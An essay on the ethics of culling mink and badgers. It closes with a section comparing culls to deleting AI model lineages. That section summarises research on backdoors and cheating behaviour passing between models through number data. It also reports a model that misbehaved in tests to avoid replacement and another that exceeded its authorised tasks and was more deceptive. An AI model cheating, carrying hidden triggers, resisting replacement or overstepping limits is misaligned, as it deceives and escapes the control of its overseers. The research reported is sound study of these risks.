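Killing a healthy mink to deprive the virus of a host does not use the mink in the way that a cannibal uses his victim. As a supporter of the total cull could argue, this makes the killing less objectionable. But it is not enough to justify the killing, because knocking the man off the bridge would not use him either, and that is still impermissible.

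### The lesser evil

The cull in zone 3 therefore needed a lesser-evil justification. Under this kind of justification, the victims keep their rights, but a good far greater than the harm overrides those rights. The usual example is diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Many philosophers also think that the victims then have a claim to compensation, which Denmark could give the farmers but not the dead mink.

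Some philosophers, including Quong, argue instead that people may give extra weight to their own lives. On this view, you may kill the falling man even though he keeps his rights. That permission is hard to extend to a government, which is not defending its own life. But a government could claim a special duty to its citizens, like the duty parents have to their children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar argues that such duties can change which outcome is the lesser evil. They would give Danish ministers a reason to put Danish lives first, but a healthy mink would still not be a threat.

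In zone 3, ministers had to weigh the deaths of about 4 million mink against the infections and new variants that might have appeared in 2021. The right choice depends partly on how much a mink's life matters.

### Rights, welfare and shared health

Tom Regan set out the best-known theory of animal rights in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that many animals, including mammals past infancy, have beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own. He concluded that they have value in themselves, and that nobody may harm them just because the total benefit to others would outweigh the harm.

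Regan allowed some killing. He accepted that people may kill rabid foxes that have bitten children and are likely to attack again. He also thought that if a lifeboat would sink unless the passengers threw out either a dog or a human, they should throw out the dog, because a human loses more by dying. His theory might therefore permit killing infected mink. Killing mink far from the infected ones would be much harder to defend, because SSI had not shown that Denmark faced a choice as stark as the one in the lifeboat.

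Culling badgers is harder still to defend, because even an infected badger mainly threatens cattle and farmers' incomes, not human lives. McCulloch and Reiss (2017), in *Bovine Tuberculosis and Badger Culling in England*, applied five theories of animal rights to the badger cull. All five theories count against culling, and they also support doing nothing over vaccinating badgers. Regan and Gary Francione prefer doing nothing because they want to abolish livestock farming. The other theorists object that vaccination causes badgers some suffering, generally not for their own benefit.

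The objection to vaccination seems too strict. A night in a cage trap and an injection are a small burden compared with being shot, and the vaccine may protect the badger, although TB rarely kills badgers. Doing nothing also harms animals while farming continues, because farmers must send infected cattle to slaughter. Supporters of culling therefore argue that killing badgers saves cattle. A rights theorist can reply that people, not badgers, decide to slaughter the cattle, and that a cow's right to live does not entitle anyone to shoot a healthy badger.

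Many people hold the less demanding view that it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily but acceptable to kill them humanely for a good enough reason. The philosopher Robert Nozick described this position as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", meaning that animals' interests may be sacrificed for a greater good but humans' may not. On this view, wounding badgers with bad shots is a more serious problem than killing healthy ones cleanly. Critics reply that an animal's inability to reason does not lessen its pain, and that even a painless death deprives a healthy animal of the rest of its life.

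Utilitarians judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare and give similar interests equal weight, whatever the species. In their utilitarian analysis, also from 2017, McCulloch and Reiss concluded that vaccination was the best policy for badgers. This conclusion depends on vaccination working, for which there is still little direct evidence. It also depends partly on the public's fondness for badgers. By that reasoning, rats would have less protection than badgers just because fewer people like them.

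Teams in the randomised trial killed about 11,000 badgers, and by the trial's own estimate culling prevented about 89 confirmed breakdowns inside the proactive areas, or roughly 120 badgers killed for each breakdown prevented. That number would be far higher if it took into account the extra breakdowns on neighbouring land, and lower if it included the benefits after culling stopped or left out the badgers killed in the reactive areas. A utilitarian would have to decide whether preventing one breakdown, with its slaughtered cattle, lost income and distress, is worth killing about 120 badgers.

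McCulloch and Reiss (2017) proposed that governments make such comparisons routine by carrying out an animal welfare impact assessment for every policy that significantly affects animals capable of suffering. Ministers could see from the assessment which animals a policy would harm, but not how to weigh them against people.

In *Animal Ethics and the Culling of Badgers*, a reply to their work, Rollin (2017) stresses that both the utilitarian and the rights-based analysis reject culling where there are other viable options. Critics of the badger cull could point to better cattle testing and vaccination. Denmark had fewer proven alternatives in October 2020, so the same reasoning supports killing infected mink more strongly than killing badgers.

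Other critics start from One Health, an approach to policy that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. Chris Degeling, Zohar Lederman and Melanie Rock used bird flu as their example in "Culling and the Common Good" (2016). They argued that health is a good humans share with other species, which makes it hard to justify routinely destroying animals to protect people. In "Stamping Out Animal Culling" (2021), Lederman, Manuel Magalhães-Sant'Ana and Teck Chuan Voo argued that the government's own data did not justify the English badger culls. They called for a halt until better evidence was available, and for a randomised comparison with other methods.

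Concern for animal health can also support a cull that saves more animals than it kills. The foot-and-mouth simulations by Tildesley and colleagues suggest that culling neighbouring farms reduced the total number of farms that lost their animals in 2001. If the model is right, some healthy animals died so that a larger number could avoid the disease or the cull. Treating health as a shared good does not settle whether that was fair to the animals that died.

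The evidence on badgers has also changed since 2021. Birch and colleagues found a fall in breakdowns, which makes it harder to argue that nothing was working. A randomised comparison is still the best way to separate the effect of culling from that of the blood test. The practical objection is that a comparison would take years, and farmers would keep losing cattle in the meantime.

### Mink that were about to die anyway

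If the usual four in five of the 15.6 million mink culled were being raised for their fur rather than for breeding, about 12.5 million would have died within weeks or a couple of months anyway. The other 3 million or so, the breeding animals, lost much more of their lives.

For a utilitarian, the cull was far less harmful than the headline figure suggests, because the fur animals lost only a few weeks in wire cages, and those weeks may not have been pleasant. The timing also mattered little to most farmers in zone 3, who still sold or kept the pelts.

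A rights theorist would not readily accept this discount. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill a hostage on Friday, but somebody else kills her on Wednesday. The second killer has taken only two days of her life, but the kidnapper's plans don't excuse him. Similarly, someone who believes that mink have a right to live will object to killing them both in a cull and for fur. But anyone who accepts fur farming can hardly complain that the fur animals died a few weeks early, and has to base any objection on the breeding animals, the farmers' losses or the law.

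The fur season also reduces the benefit of the cull. Most of the mink would have been dead by the new year, so killing them early could prevent infections only during those last weeks. SSI was mainly worried about the summer of 2021, when the risk would depend almost entirely on the breeding animals. Counting all 15.6 million deaths therefore exaggerates both the harm of the cull and the number of future hosts it removed. The fairest comparison for the following year is between the lives of about 3 million breeding mink and the danger that they and their kits would have posed.

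Unlike most of the mink, healthy badgers were not already due to be killed for their fur, so a cull took more from each of them. Supporters of the badger cull have to apply the same reasoning to cattle. Farmers would eventually have sent most of the cattle slaughtered because of TB to the abattoir anyway, so preventing a TB outbreak in a herd usually lengthens a cow's life but does not give it a natural lifespan.

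### Do people owe the animals a costlier alternative?

People created much of the danger from both mink and badgers, by carrying the virus into crowded mink sheds and by moving infected cattle around the country. McMahan's argument about the careful driver is that when somebody has to bear a harm, fairness means it should be the person who chose the risky activity. Mink farmers chose to keep thousands of animals close together, and the state allowed them to. The mink had no choice, so it seems fair that farmers and the state should pay a good deal to avoid killing healthy ones.

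Thomson might disagree, because she thinks it makes no difference whether a villain or a gust of wind pushed the fat man off the cliff. But in her example the person on the deck did not push him. Otsuka discusses a case of Quong's in which a meteor is about to hit you and your only shelter is your tiny car, where a third party has put a stranger without his consent. Quong thinks you may drag the stranger out to his death because the car is yours, while Otsuka is not sure. Far fewer people would agree with Quong if you had locked the stranger in yourself. Mink farmers had bred and caged their animals, so it is not enough to say that the mink belonged to them.

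This argument has a limit, because most of the people at greatest risk had not chosen to farm mink or profit from it. The first Danish outbreak reached a nursing home, whose residents owed the mink nothing that could justify raising their own risk of death. Human responsibility for the danger is therefore a good reason to spend more on alternatives to culling, but not to accept one that protects vulnerable people less well.

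Denmark could have afforded to spend more on testing and protective equipment. Officials first estimated that closing the industry would cost about 2.6 billion kroner, or over 2 million kroner for each of the country's 1,147 mink farms. That sum would have paid for a great deal of both while farmers in zone 3 kept their breeding animals unmated. Such a plan might still have failed, but SSI had not compared it with a total cull.

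In England, the duty falls on both farmers and the government. Protecting farms and improving cattle tests and vaccines may cost more than shooting badgers in some places, but it is fairer for people who profit from cattle to pay that cost than for badgers to die. A farmer who has taken every precaution and still has infected badgers next door has a much better case for a cull than one who has taken none, but a cull across 100 km² kills the badgers around both farms.

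## How strong must the evidence be before a whole population is killed?

No single standard of proof suits every cull. Weak evidence can be enough if the disease could kill many people and a later cull would come too late. The evidence must be much better if waiting a few weeks would do little harm, because nobody can bring the animals back if the fear proves mistaken. The strictest form of the precautionary principle does not help determine how much better.

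### Why strict precaution rules out everything

Under a strict precautionary principle, governments must avoid any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so the principle forbids them all.

Denmark's choice in November 2020 fits his description. Leaving the mink alive might have produced a dangerous variant. Killing them meant sending people into sheds full of infected animals and disposing of millions of carcasses, which later threatened drinking water. Clearing only the zones around infected farms carried both kinds of risk on a smaller scale. Strict precaution, taken literally, would have ruled out all three options.

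Sunstein argues that people still find the precautionary principle useful because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they tend to see nature as benign. They worry most about dangers that easily come to mind, react to how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of the remedy. The SSI director's warning about "a new Wuhan" encouraged two of these mistakes, because it recalled a disaster everyone was living through and SSI never estimated how likely a repeat was. The perturbation effect in badgers is the kind of side effect people overlook.

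The objection does not apply to the weaker version of the precautionary principle in the Rio declaration, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. But critics call that version trivial, since no sensible person demands certainty before taking precautions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the two complaints together the dilemma objection, because they imply that the principle is either trivial or self-defeating.

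### Steel's repair

Steel rejects several easy solutions. One is to ignore any danger below a fixed level of evidence, but the dangers of the precaution may pass that level too. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision, but then a surgeon who gives antibiotics to prevent an infection would never have to consider resistant bacteria. Some philosophers argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This principle cannot justify regulation, because regulating is itself an action. It clearly counts against a cull, because the government orders the killing.

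Steel's own version keeps the Rio idea as a constraint on decision rules, which must not let scientific uncertainty block action indefinitely. Each decision then needs a rule that states how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

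If a government should stop anything that might seriously harm people, then it should kill the mink. But burying millions of them might also seriously harm people, so the same rule counts against the cull and is inconsistent. A narrower rule is that the government should remove animals if there is good evidence that they are spreading a dangerous disease to people. This rule supports killing the infected herds in North Jutland and gives no reason against it. But it does not cover the healthy herds in southern Jutland, because they were not spreading anything. To cover those herds, ministers would have needed a rule that accepts much weaker evidence, and the weaker the evidence a rule accepts, the more likely it is to also count against the cull because of some side effect.

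If the rule counts only harm to human health, the deaths of 15 million mink have no bearing on consistency. If it counts the deaths of healthy animals as serious harm, almost every large cull fails, since those deaths are certain. *One Health as a moral dilemma* argues that officials who cull healthy animals should openly state their assumptions about the animals' moral status. It also proposes that peripheral human interests should not justify serious harm to an animal's basic interests. Protecting people from a lethal virus is not a peripheral interest, but keeping export markets open, one of Canada's reasons for killing the ostriches, might be.

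### Birch's four tests

Steel's conditions don't specify who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024; not the Birch of the 2024 badger study) proposes giving that decision to a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens, who would apply four tests to each option. He designed the tests for decisions about beings that might be able to suffer, such as crabs, but he illustrates them with lockdowns and pesticide bans, and they also work for culls.

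The first test is permissibility in principle, meaning whether a measure could be acceptable in the right circumstances, given human rights law and the society's values. Birch expects few options to fail, though compulsory vaccination might if the panel found it deeply unethical. In a country that farms mink for fur, a mink cull would almost certainly pass, although the government would still need a law that allowed it.

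To pass the adequacy test, a measure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reduce it as much as any permissible option would. Experts estimate what each option would achieve, and the citizens decide what is acceptable. Birch wants the experts to say how confident they are and to use a fixed scale of words for probabilities. On one scale common in the British government, a "realistic possibility" starts at 40 per cent, which he thinks is too high. But using any such scale would have been clearer than calling the risk from mink "considerable", as SSI did, because that word could mean almost any level of risk.

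Under Birch's test of reasonable necessity, a response must not cause more harm than is needed to make it adequate. His example is the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, which left other synthetic pesticides on the market. The test is stricter for governments than the usual necessity step. If the blood test misses one infected animal in ten, killing all forty goats passes the usual step, but it fails Birch's test if blood testing is enough to make the risk acceptable.

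However, if no measure makes the risk acceptable, adequacy requires the most effective permissible one, which will often mean killing every animal. The panel could avoid this by accepting more risk. But unlike the ordinary balance step, none of the four tests directly requires it to weigh the last gain in safety against the extra deaths.

The last test is consistency. The measure should fit with how the society handles comparable risks, though a panel may break with past practice for a good reason. It should also fit with the government's other measures, unlike Britain's policy of encouraging people to eat in restaurants in the summer of 2020 while it prepared for a second wave of COVID-19. The measure also should not create a new danger serious enough to justify undoing it. Denmark's switch from isolating infected herds to killing them would pass the test because isolation had failed, but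 a badger cull would fail if it caused as much TB on neighbouring farms as it prevented.

Birch's procedure takes about six days, plus an earlier consultation on the options. That is too slow for the first days of a foot-and-mouth outbreak, but not for badgers. It need not have been too slow for mink either, because Danish officials had known about the danger since June. Birch suggests that officials with no time for a panel ask themselves whether they could justify their decision to one, though he calls this a poor substitute. He would also let a panel add members to represent the animals' interests.

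The philosopher Colin Klein, commenting on an earlier version of Birch's principle, doubts that laws based on it could be specific enough to keep measures proportionate. Britain's contiguous cull had this problem, since the same rule helped in Devon but not in Surrey in the later simulations.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out how to value what a government may learn by waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. A government that leaves the land wild this year can still build on it next year, but once it builds, it cannot undo the building. If next year may bring better information, a calculation that treats the choice as now or never makes building look better than it is.

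Henry developed the same idea independently in 1974. Economists call the missing item quasi-option value, or often just option value. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

With the mink, nearly all the option value lay in the breeding animals, since the fur animals were about to die anyway.

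Irreversibility can also be a reason to cull. A government that waits a month can still kill the mink, but it cannot undo the spread of a virus that has begun to pass from person to person. Waiting is therefore useful only if the information the government is waiting for arrives before that spread begins.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the government did about the land. With culls, the information often depends on what the government does. To measure the effect of killing badgers, researchers had to kill some and leave others alone. In Denmark, clearing zones 1 and 2 could have shown whether culling slowed the spread among people, but the government cleared zone 3 soon afterwards, which made it harder to tell.

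### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A new variant has appeared in farmed animals, and p is the probability that it is dangerous to people. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, it will cause 1,000 units of harm. The government can cull all the animals now or wait for a test that will show for certain whether the variant is dangerous.

1. Culling now costs 20 units and prevents 80 per cent of the harm. The other 200 units of harm occur only if the variant is dangerous, so the expected cost is 20 + 200p.
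2. If the government waits and the variant is harmless, it pays nothing. If the variant is dangerous, the government pays 20 units for a late cull that prevents only 60 per cent of the harm, leaving 400. The expected cost is 420p.
3. Culling now is better if 20 + 200p is less than 420p, which means that p must be above 20/220, or 9.1 per cent.

The calculation so far leaves out the animals' own loss. If that loss is worth another 20 units, the expected costs become 40 + 200p for culling now and 440p for waiting, and the threshold rises to 16.7 per cent.

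In general, the threshold is C/(C + D), where C is all the harm the cull does and D is the extra harm that delay causes if the danger is real. The danger's total harm of 1,000 units does not appear in the formula. A terrible worst case therefore justifies an immediate cull only if waiting would make it sufficiently worse.

The threshold also depends on how much value a person places on the animals, so two people who agree on all the science can still disagree about whether to cull. For somebody who values their loss at 200 units, C is 220 and the threshold is 52 per cent.

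Now suppose the government forgets that it can wait, and compares culling now only with never culling, which has an expected cost of 1,000p. Leaving out the animals' loss again, it will cull whenever p is above 2.5 per cent, although the correct threshold is 9.1 per cent. If p is 5 per cent, culling now costs 30 units on average and waiting for the test costs 21, so keeping the choice open is worth 9 units.

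### What the example leaves out

Small changes to the assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Threshold without the animals' loss | Threshold with the animals' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The test misses a quarter of dangerous variants | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| There is no useful test | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| A late cull prevents only 20% of the harm | 3.2% | 6.3% |
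| There is an even chance that culling does nothing | 16.7% | 28.6% |

Tests rarely settle whether to cull. A perfect experiment could have shown that Cluster 5 was harmless, but SSI's stronger argument was about variants that might evolve the following summer, which the experiment could not have tested. Anyone who wanted to wait in November 2020 therefore needed to wait for something else, such as evidence that the zone cull was working.

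Delay also does more harm when a disease spreads quickly. In October 2020 the number of Danish farms known to be infected doubled about every two weeks. Tuberculosis in badgers changes over years, so the English government had time to demand much better evidence before a cull.

The last row of the table concerns the cull itself. Officials need evidence that killing the animals will work as well as evidence that the disease is dangerous. Johansen and Penrith (2009), in *Has Culling Been Properly Assessed as a Valid and Justified Control Intervention*, describe culling as a highly effective way to control various diseases, but whether it has been properly assessed is a fair question. According to *Brucellosis in livestock and wildlife*, some scientists consider the evidence for culling inconclusive for many diseases. *Zoonoethics and Inclusive One Health Governance for H5N1 Panzootic* (2026)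 criticizes mass culls for bird flu because wild birds go on carrying the virus, even though culls may reduce the amount of it locally for a while.

### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody knew the value of p in November 2020, but an exact figure is unnecessary if every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 16.7 per cent, the government should cull if the estimates run from 20 to 60 per cent. If they run from 1 to 60 per cent, it needs another way to decide.

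One candidate is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the animals' loss counts as 20 units, the worst outcome is a loss of 240 units if we cull now and 440 if we wait. Under maximin, culling is therefore the right choice however unlikely the danger is.

Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice. The two rules can conflict. If the animals' loss is worth 200 units, culling now still has the better worst outcome, a loss of 420 units against 620 for waiting. But a needless cull loses 220 units, whereas waiting when the variant is dangerous loses only 200 more than culling at once, so waiting minimises the greatest regret. Steel points out that different writers have used each rule to interpret the precautionary principle, which cannot mean both.

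Steel also discusses Stephen Gardiner's proposal to use maximin only when four conditions hold: nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might lead to a catastrophe. The total mink cull fails at least two of these conditions, since it was very expensive and could not stop dangerous variants from arising in people. Steel objects that the decision is easy when all four conditions hold, so the rule gives little guidance in harder cases.

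### Officials who are blamed for only one mistake

The worked example assumes that the person deciding cares equally about both kinds of error, but officials have reasons to worry more about failing to cull. If they wait and the variant proves dangerous, people fall ill and the public can see who was at fault. A needless cull often can't be proved needless, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the animals had lived.

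If an official counts all the extra harm from delay but only a quarter of the 40 units of loss from the cull, the threshold in the invented example falls from 16.7 to 4.8 per cent, even though the evidence and the public interest are unchanged.

Officials are unlikely to admit to this bias, so it is hard to know how much it affects real decisions. The Danish finance minister's remark that the world was watching was about how the decision would look, which gave ministers a reason to prefer the total cull even if a smaller one would have been nearly as safe. Interest groups can add to the pressure. Sunstein suggests that European farmers invoked precaution against genetically modified crops partly to hold back their American competitors.

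Officials can also face blame for culling. In 2003 Singapore culled stray cats out of a mistaken fear that they were spreading SARS, and *Justice Is the Missing Link in One Health* reports that the public was outraged. The inquiry into the mink cull may make Danish officials slower to order another cull, even a necessary one.

A partial remedy is to publish the estimated probability, the expected benefit and the number of healthy animals at stake before deciding whether to cull. Critics could then check for both kinds of error. A citizens' panel would also help, because its members' careers would not depend on the decision.

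### The case for acting early

The best argument for acting early is that proof of danger may come only after the danger is out of control. Danish sequencing results took up to three weeks, and at October's rate of spread, the number of infected farms would nearly triple in that time. The clearest proof that an animal virus spreads well among people is that it has already done so, and by then killing the animals cannot stop it.

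An early cull can also be much smaller, as Denmark's might have been had it begun in August, so an official who waits for good evidence before killing any animals may end up killing far more.

This is a strong argument for killing infected herds quickly, and sometimes neighbouring herds. It is much weaker for healthy herds far away, because there are many of them and each is very unlikely to affect the outbreak in the next few weeks. Officials who act early will also sometimes be wrong, as they were about Singapore's cats.

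### The case for acting in stages

Governments usually have options between killing every animal and killing none. Suppose the government in the invented example can immediately cull the quarter of the animals nearest the outbreak and kill the rest only if the test confirms the danger. The first stage costs 10 units, including the animals' loss, and the second costs 30. Most infected animals are near the outbreak, so the two stages together prevent 75 per cent of the harm.

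| Policy | Cost if the variant is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the test | 0 | 440 | below 6.3% |
| Cull a quarter now, the rest if necessary | 10 | 290 | 6.3% to 37.5% |
| Cull everything now | 40 | 240 | above 37.5% |

Killing all the animals at once now requires p to be above 37.5 per cent instead of 16.7. This result holds only if culling the first quarter of the animals provides more than a quarter of the benefit of acting early. If the two stages together prevented only 65 per cent of the harm, staging would have no advantage at any value of p. Staged culls therefore suit diseases that spread locally, if officials can tell where the infection is.

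According to *Signalling and responding to zoonotic threats using a One Health approach*, Dutch ministers began in May 2020 by requiring mink farmers to report infections, banning the transport of mink and manure, tightening hygiene rules and keeping visitors out. Officials also screened every mink farm for antibodies. The virus kept spreading between farms, so on 3 June the government decided to kill all the mink on infected farms.

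Denmark could also claim to have acted in stages, since *SARS-CoV-2 as a Zooanthroponotic Infection* describes the total cull as the final step after local and then regional culling. But ministers ordered the total cull before they could know whether the regional one had worked.

A review date would have given the government a reason to gather more evidence. For breeding mink outside the zones, the natural deadline was the start of mating, which farmers could have delayed. The government could have announced in advance that it would kill them if the virus kept appearing on new farms outside the zones, or if tests showed that workers were still bringing it onto farms. Waiting would have carried some risk, though not much from Cluster 5, which had probably died out already.

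Reviews work only if officials can change course afterwards. England's multi-year licences let badger culling continue for two seasons after the government promised to end it. Reviews also have to be timed to how fast the disease spreads. At October's rate of spread, the number of infected Danish farms would have grown about eightfold in the six weeks that officials planned to wait before retesting isolated herds.

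## What do culls imply for deleting a whole line of AI models?

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in one AI model could delete every related model as a precaution, much as Denmark killed mink far from any infected farm. Past culls give little support for this, because a developer can take models out of service and store them, which nobody could do with mink. Deletion is easiest to defend when someone could steal a stored model and do great harm with it. No published author seems to have compared mass deletion with an animal cull, so the parallel is an inference.

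### How models are related

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Companies usually train a large base model, saving copies of its weights along the way (checkpoints), and then train it further for particular jobs (fine-tuning) instead of training each product from scratch. They may also distil a model by training a second model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the first (the teacher). A base model and all the checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and distilled models derived from it form a model lineage.

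Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model into a chat assistant and a coding assistant, then distils a small phone model from the coding assistant. Engineers later discover that the coding assistant sometimes puts security holes in the programs it writes. If the fault came from the examples used to fine-tune the coding assistant, the phone model may have it too, but the chat assistant should not. If it came from the base model, all three may have it. The company needs good training records to tell where the fault came from, just as vets need records of animal movements.

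A fault could also pass between the two March products if engineers used text from one to train the other. Filtering that text may not prevent this.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

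1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names cats more than it did before.

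The original explanation relied on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A preference that slightly shifts the teacher's weights also affects the numbers the teacher produces. When the student learns to produce those numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction, and it acquires some of the preference.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more worrying than a fondness for cats. They made a teacher model cheat at chess, for example by altering the position on the board, against a program it could not beat fairly. They then trained three student models on 100,000 number sequences the teacher had generated. The students cheated or tried to in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat did so in at most 7.3 per cent.

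In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its numbers did the same for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never answered other prompts in French. A trait that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

The conditions in both experiments favoured transfer. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number as well as from the numbers it produced. Without those probabilities, the French backdoor needed 50 times as much data and reached 17 per cent at best. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training.

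Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one series of tests, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the highest figure was 13.1 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it by fine-tuning all the weights of a small model. Calling the effect an "artifact" is therefore too strong, although it clearly depends on the training settings.

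The main question for anyone thinking of deleting a lineage is whether traits pass only between related models. Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models, training student models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal. They counted how many students developed a stronger preference for that animal than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
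|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was much stronger within the same model but also occurred between unrelated models. With a different method, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word, related teachers had no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own base model.

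Other experiments found little or no transfer between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on the outputs of an unrelated teacher that was good at counting letters, and the student scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control. A student related to the teacher improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences in each direction between two model families and concluded that none transferred. A model's relation to an affected model is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to its risk, much like a farm's distance from an infected farm.

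Traits can also spread through the scores that a judge model gives to a student's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this in 17 of 48 experimental designs, but detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Engineers who test relatives only for the original fault could therefore miss what those models have acquired.

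### What developers and regulators do now

Developers mostly keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons were users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and safety. The safety concern was that, in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement when it had no other way to object.

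A company can retire an AI model without deleting it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for customers, defines a retired model as one no longer available for use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to do the same for other models. Its reason was that the cost of running old models rises with their number, though storing their weights is much cheaper.

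A company can act on a model's fault without deleting the model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks and was more deceptive than its predecessor. An OpenAI executive later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Cancelling a release leaves the weights intact, so a company can study the fault or continue training from the same base model.

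Governments can also withdraw a model without deleting it. The US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Anthropic had released updates to its Fable models by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. By then it had also paused the general release of new advanced models and was building systems to protect weights from theft.

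The clearest examples of compulsory deletion come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly collected data from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo app company, ninety days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained user data. Read literally, that wording covers a whole line of models if the base model was trained on the data.

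But these orders are not precautionary culls, because the FTC did not claim that each model was dangerous. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the models were a product of the data, so a company that deleted only the data would have kept much of what it had gained from it. The remedy may also be losing favour. In 2026 the FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard such deletions as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360.

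### Could deletion wrong a model?

Hardly anyone doubts that mink can suffer, but nobody knows whether AI models can. In "Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that many safety measures, such as constraint, deception, alteration and killing, would raise serious ethical questions if applied to humans or animals. They conclude that safety and welfare are in moderately strong tension, and recommend measures that serve both where possible. In "AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment" (2025), Bradley and Saad similarly argue that developers should avoid both building AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration.

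In "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman propose that developers store enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. If people eventually decide that these systems mattered, they could restore them and treat them better. Because the argument is about keeping that option open, it requires only that nobody can yet rule out that models have interests.

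Some campaigners object even to retiring models. Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay its author calls unfinished, that retirement is disrespectful because many older Claude models expressed a strong aversion to it. Newer models express less, which Starlight suspects is a sign that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. This argument is hard to test because both aversion and its absence count as evidence of harm. Models may also express aversion because they learn from human writing, which is full of people who do not want to die. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

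The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that AI models are conscious. In "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive and not just on carrying out the right computations. He also thinks people are too ready to see a mind in anything that uses language fluently. If he is right and only conscious beings can have interests, deleting a language model does not wrong the model, though users and researchers might still lose something valuable.

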